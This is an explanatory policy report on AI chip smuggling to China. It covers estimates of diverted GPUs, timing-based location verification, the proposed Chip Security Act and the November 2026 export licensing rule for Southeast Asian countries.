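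Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China said in *Moolenaar* (2026) that Teter's account of chip diversion differed from Jensen Huang's, but he gave no details. He also referred to "the Alice Huang smuggling ring" as if its existence were established, though prosecutors had announced no charges against Alice Huang or Megaspeed.

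### How many chips smugglers have moved

Moolenaar's range for illegally obtained chips in China, tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, is close to one that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. If Moolenaar relied on their estimate, his range covers only one year, and the total by 2026 should be higher.

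Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers can either add up reported deals and guess how many others stayed secret, or compare a region's imports with what its data centres appear to hold. Both estimates can be far off, because black-market sellers may exaggerate their stock and the hardware missing from data centres may be in warehouses, as Nvidia said some of Megaspeed's hardware was.

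If the allegations are true, the criminal cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. At the server prices given earlier, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would buy about 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers in one transaction. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each held eight. Houston, Florida and ALX add perhaps a few thousand more. The total is around 20,000 to 25,000 GPUs, already within the "tens of thousands" at the bottom of Moolenaar's range.

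The true number must be higher unless prosecutors have caught almost everyone. If all of Company-1's purchases went to China, they alone would account for 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs. Cotton's letter put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of one American company's worldwide data-centre sales, which would be about $2 billion if that company was Nvidia. At the same server prices, that would buy another 32,000 to 53,000 GPUs, though they may all still be in Southeast Asia. The lower end of Moolenaar's range therefore looks too low, while the upper end is possible but much harder to test.

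The December hearings did not produce a better figure. McGuire thought their most important purpose was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and he called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". He wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. This would be slow, but the result would be much closer to a count than any figure now public.

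### Why the court cases are a poor sample

Six investigations are too few to show how common each method is, and they are not a random selection. Suppose smugglers disguised the goods in 20 operations and hid the owner in another 20. If investigators caught ten of the first group and only one of the second, a reader of the indictments would think that smugglers rarely hide ownership, even though they used both methods equally often.

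There are good reasons to expect this bias. Agents in the Houston case could walk into an American warehouse and watch the relabelling. In an ownership case, investigators may need company and bank records from several countries, and the servers may be where they are supposed to be. The government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024 without announcing a charge. Prosecutors also prefer cases with defendants they can arrest, and every American case in the table has at least one person within reach of a US court.

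Another reason dummy servers may be under-represented is that nobody opens a case when a replica fools every inspector. Prosecutors have described the method only once, which could mean that it is rare or that it usually works.

The cases are also old by the time they become public. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but a grand jury didn't indict him until September 2026. Smugglers who started in 2026 may already have changed their methods, especially since the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026.

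## Checks that do not rely on labels or warehouse visits

Researchers and members of Congress want checks that use more than what a customer displays in a warehouse. Most of all, they want a signal from the chip itself. The Commerce Department has begun requiring licences for shipments to the Southeast Asian countries on most of the known smuggling routes, so officials can question a buyer before any servers leave.

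### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Location verification uses technical means to confirm roughly where a chip is. GPS is a poor tool for this, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because smugglers could falsify its signals and because those signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed timing a chip's replies instead.

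The method first has to establish which chip is replying. Newer chips such as the H100 contain a secret key, in effect a very long random number, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key on record. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip combines this number with its secret key to produce a signature, which it sends back. The landmark can check the signature against the public key without seeing the secret one. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply would fail the check.

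The landmark also times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

Suppose a server should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets its signed reply after 10 milliseconds. If the signals travelled over fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km of Singapore. It can't be in mainland China, whose nearest part is about twice as far away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A cautious regulator might instead assume the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio and laser links are faster than fibre. The limit would then be 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

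The test also depends on how far the landmark is from China. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the city is only a little over 800 km from the southern tip of China's Yunnan province. The regulator would need a reply in under 8 milliseconds, or replies to several landmarks whose circles overlap only outside China.

Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light. Busy networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all lengthen the round trip, and an owner could also slow the reply on purpose. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one might come from a chip in China or from one in Johor with a bad connection. This evidence depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could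 have a different machine reply in the chip's place.

### What a silent server would show

A dummy server has no GPU and no key, so no dummy in Company-1's warehouses could have sent a valid reply. The alleged relabelling would not have affected the check either, because the landmark does not use stickers to verify a chip.

But even a real server can't reply while it is boxed up, and Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing gives little information during shipping and warehousing, before anyone deploys the chips. In August 2025, a landmark would have received no reply from Company-1's servers whether they were in its warehouses or switched off in China.

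A deadline would make a server's failure to respond much more informative. If every exported server had to answer a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery, most of the servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May would have been overdue by the August audit. Company-1 would have had to switch on thousands of real machines nearby or explain why it could not. An honest buyer whose data centre was late could ask for more time and let an inspector test a few units.

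SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers. A tracker can show where a shipment goes before anyone plugs in a server. But officials have to pick the shipment beforehand, so this works best when they already suspect someone.

A prompt reply from every chip could have helped settle the dispute over where Megaspeed's hardware was, but it would not have shown who controlled the company.

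### Tests, costs and false alarms

Researchers have demonstrated timing-based verification on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This is good evidence that the method can work on existing chips, but much weaker evidence about how well it would work across millions of chips, some of them held by people trying to defeat it.

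In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An honest company might well use it to find stolen equipment, but a customer hiding servers would have no reason to run it. It would not have helped with Company-1 unless Supermicro or the government had required the company to run it and had received the results.

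IAPS first estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It later estimated that the network would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, Transformer reported. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, though renting existing cloud servers could be cheaper. Company-1 was ordering servers by the thousand, and $12.5 million would buy only a few dozen of them.

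Following up the alerts could cost far more. Suppose there are a million controlled chips abroad, smugglers have taken 10,000 of them to China, and none of those 10,000 sends a satisfactory reply. If 2% of the other 990,000 are offline for innocent reasons, the system flags 29,800 chips and only about a third of the alerts are real. These numbers are invented, but ordinary faults could easily outnumber smuggled chips. BIS could not investigate each alert individually, but it could group them by customer. A buyer with 2,000 unresponsive servers would then stand out from one with a few broken machines.

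In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They preferred a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and thought it more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having customers mail in hardware. They expected the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

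CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommended that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. If Supermicro had received the alerts itself, the salesmen who allegedly pressured its compliance staff to release shipments could also have pressured them to ignore servers that did not respond.

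### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. That was a week after the Supermicro indictment became public.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip (text quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within the same year, the department would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering.

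The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, though the bill is often described as a tracking mandate. The options include timed signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) also allowed American companies to certify that they still had secure control of all their chips.

If the department required new servers to send signals by a deadline, the law could have exposed Company-1 within months. If it accepted scheduled audits instead, a seller could comply by using the kind of check that allegedly failed in August 2025. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sound practical point that "periodic" inspections should happen at random or with very short notice. The department might still be able to reject a weak audit under the requirement for reliable verification.

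The timetable is slow too. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, half as long as the committee's version. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until about four years after the bill became law. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Inspectors could then check servers against that record.

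In July 2026 the Senate was expected to attach the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks' office. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so attaching measures to it can help them pass when they might otherwise stall. Negotiations continued in November, and the Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of the year, including AI OVERWATCH and MATCH.

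### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said they never put it in writing. But his account fits the H100 demonstration, and the industry's doubts are more convincing about whether the technique would work at scale than about whether it works at all.

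Nvidia has also warned against putting backdoors and kill switches in chips because either could give attackers a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, points out that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A timed reply needs neither of these mechanisms. But any new software that answers outside messages can have flaws, and attackers would have much more reason to target the key if regulators relied on it. Independent security testing would be worth paying for before a mandate.

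Foster's next proposal would strengthen this objection. He plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to a kill switch than a location check is, and foreign customers might reasonably suspect that location checks would lead to licensing.

The timing method locates a chip only to within hundreds of kilometres and needs no access to the data on it. But the operator of the landmarks can see when a chip is online, which a customer might consider sensitive. Some secure data centres also have no outside connection. The bill's supporters say such sites could use audits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This exception is sensible for a military laboratory, but it would need strict limits because the timing method cannot distinguish an offline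 server from a missing one.

Chipmakers fear that foreign customers will reject American hardware if it reports its location. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Huawei would like to sell an alternative, though its chips remain far behind. Companies in favour of the bill, including tracking firms, disputed that it would hurt sales in a June 2026 letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters say verification would make it safe to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia. The tracking firms would profit from a mandate, but the supporters' argument has become stronger since the United States began requiring licences for Malaysia. A buyer there might well prefer a chip that reports a rough location to one that needs months of paperwork.

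A mandate for new exports would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved. Nvidia could offer a software update for H100s and later models, but someone running them in China would have no reason to install it. The older A100s in the Houston and Florida cases lack the necessary identity feature. The bill would also cover later transfers of chips already abroad, so it could help with a server that is still in Malaysia and is lawfully transferred.

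Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The second criticism is right that location does not show who owns a chip or who uses it remotely. It is less persuasive in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors say the servers were in a different country from the one on the paperwork. A rough location would have been enough to reveal that mismatch.

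### The November 2026 licensing rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that changes how it treats buyers like Company-1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

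Company-1 was probably based in one of those countries, because several of its neighbours were already on the list. Under the new rule, someone would have had to apply for a licence and name the end user before the servers left. An official could then have asked where 5,000 servers would run and who would pay for the electricity.

An application can rest on false papers, however, such as the leases that Chang allegedly helped produce. Before approving the sale, BIS would need to contact the landlord and the power company, or send someone to the data centre. Staging 50 megawatts of power and cooling is much harder than staging a warehouse full of boxes. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, so it could require location checks on large orders without waiting for Congress.

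Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transactions. This spares American cloud companies much paperwork, but it makes it more important to know who really owns an American buyer. Janford Realtor, the Florida front in an earlier case, was an American company on paper. A licence requirement also does nothing about goods that nobody declares as AI chips, such as the relabelled GPUs in the Houston case.

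The rule's other main change concerns rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't safely avoid asking who the data centre's customers are.

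The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, or fewer than 100 eight-GPU servers, and operators must count the combined performance of linked data centres that work as one. An operator that starts serving such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence once it passes the threshold. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use, are exempt.

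The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In practice, a large buyer in Malaysia now has to explain who owns it and whom it serves, which are the central questions about Megaspeed. A seller can also no longer assume that a huge order is for lawful rental to Chinese firms, an innocent explanation that would once have been available to Company-1.

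The restriction could increase smuggling, though. A Chinese company that can no longer rent enough chips in Malaysia has a stronger reason to buy them on the black market. Smugglers could also move to countries that the rule doesn't cover. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against those that tolerate evasion.

Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore replied that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws. Singapore was also discussing the details with American officials. BIS still needs Singapore's cooperation for inspections there.

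### The committee's other bills

The House Select Committee on China released its report on the day of the April hearing and recommended four bills by name in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). None deals directly with dummy servers, moved labels or false buyers.

The MATCH Act covers exports of chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced chips openly destined for countries of concern, and the SCALE Act would tie the number of such exports to China's own production. The two chip bills could affect smuggling indirectly by changing how many chips China can buy legally, but a smuggler who lies about the destination is already breaking the law.

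The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict cloud access in the same way as exports, whereas the November rule works mainly by controlling the chips that go into data centres. The bill would give controls on rented computing a stronger legal basis, but it would not reveal whether a warehouse held real servers.

After the Supermicro indictment, the committee separately recommended passing the Chip Security Act, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Of all the bills the committee backed, this one could most plausibly have exposed the alleged scheme.

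### Inspectors, informants and customer checks

Even with location verification, better inspections would still be needed, because someone has to find out why a server does not respond. The table lists the main proposals for inspections and incentives.

| Proposal | What it might have exposed | Main cost or weakness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at short notice | Relabelling and staging before a visit | Needs consent from the host government and the company | Not required by the Chip Security Act's committee text |
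| Switching on units the inspector picks | Dummy servers | Needs power, time and an engineer | No announced BIS requirement |
| Independent auditors accredited by BIS | The "friendly" auditor and the absent one | Fees, and someone has to check the auditors | Proposed; no accreditation system as of July |
| More officers abroad | Little, unless visits also improve | Part of a $450 million budget request | Requested for 2027 |
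| Rewards for informants | Anything that insiders saw | False or self-interested tips | Proposed in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act |
| Checks on customers' owners and users | A hidden Chinese parent or customer | Can't follow the goods after the sale | Required by the November rule |

Independent auditors look especially promising because they could take over routine visits from BIS. Avellar suggests BIS could accredit outside firms, and exporters could carry out some checks voluntarily or as a condition of export.

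Remote video would be cheaper than sending an auditor, but Avellar warns that it is easier to stage and that a dishonest customer might even generate the footage with AI. The pictures that Sun allegedly supplied in August 2025 did not require AI. A live call in which the auditor chooses which box to open would be better, though still worse than a visit.

Rewards for informants could expose parts of a scheme that no inspection would. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. If BIS offered the same terms and collected the maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the goods, on $510 million of servers, an informant could receive more than $100 million. Actual penalties are usually far lower, but even a small fraction of that sum would change a warehouse worker's life. Informants were crucial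 in the Houston case, so rewards would probably be worth the money.

Sellers could also investigate who is behind a buyer. Avellar recommends using automated tools to search company filings for links to restricted parties, and comparing a customer's declared use with its actual business. These checks might have flagged Janford Realtor. They work best before a sale and can't show where the goods go afterwards. They would have been less useful against Company-1 if it had a plausible business and no Chinese owner on record.

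Chip factories already face a stricter version of this duty. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for companies that make and package chips for other firms. These manufacturers and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule followed the discovery that chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for a Chinese company, Sophgo, had ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

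In May 2025 the Trump administration left it unclear whether it would enforce that rule, and Moolenaar asked it to do so in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The November rule kept the presumption and reduced the ways to overcome it. It would not have stopped finished Supermicro servers from reaching China. But a similar presumption for very large server orders, requiring the seller to prove that the buyer could use the machines, would have meant verifying Company-1's leases before shipment instead of just filing them.

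BIS has been slower to act on hidden ownership. In September 2025 it issued a rule extending the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, but suspended it that November. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, subsidiaries of blacklisted companies do not automatically face the same restrictions as their parents, although the separate chip rules still cover subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.
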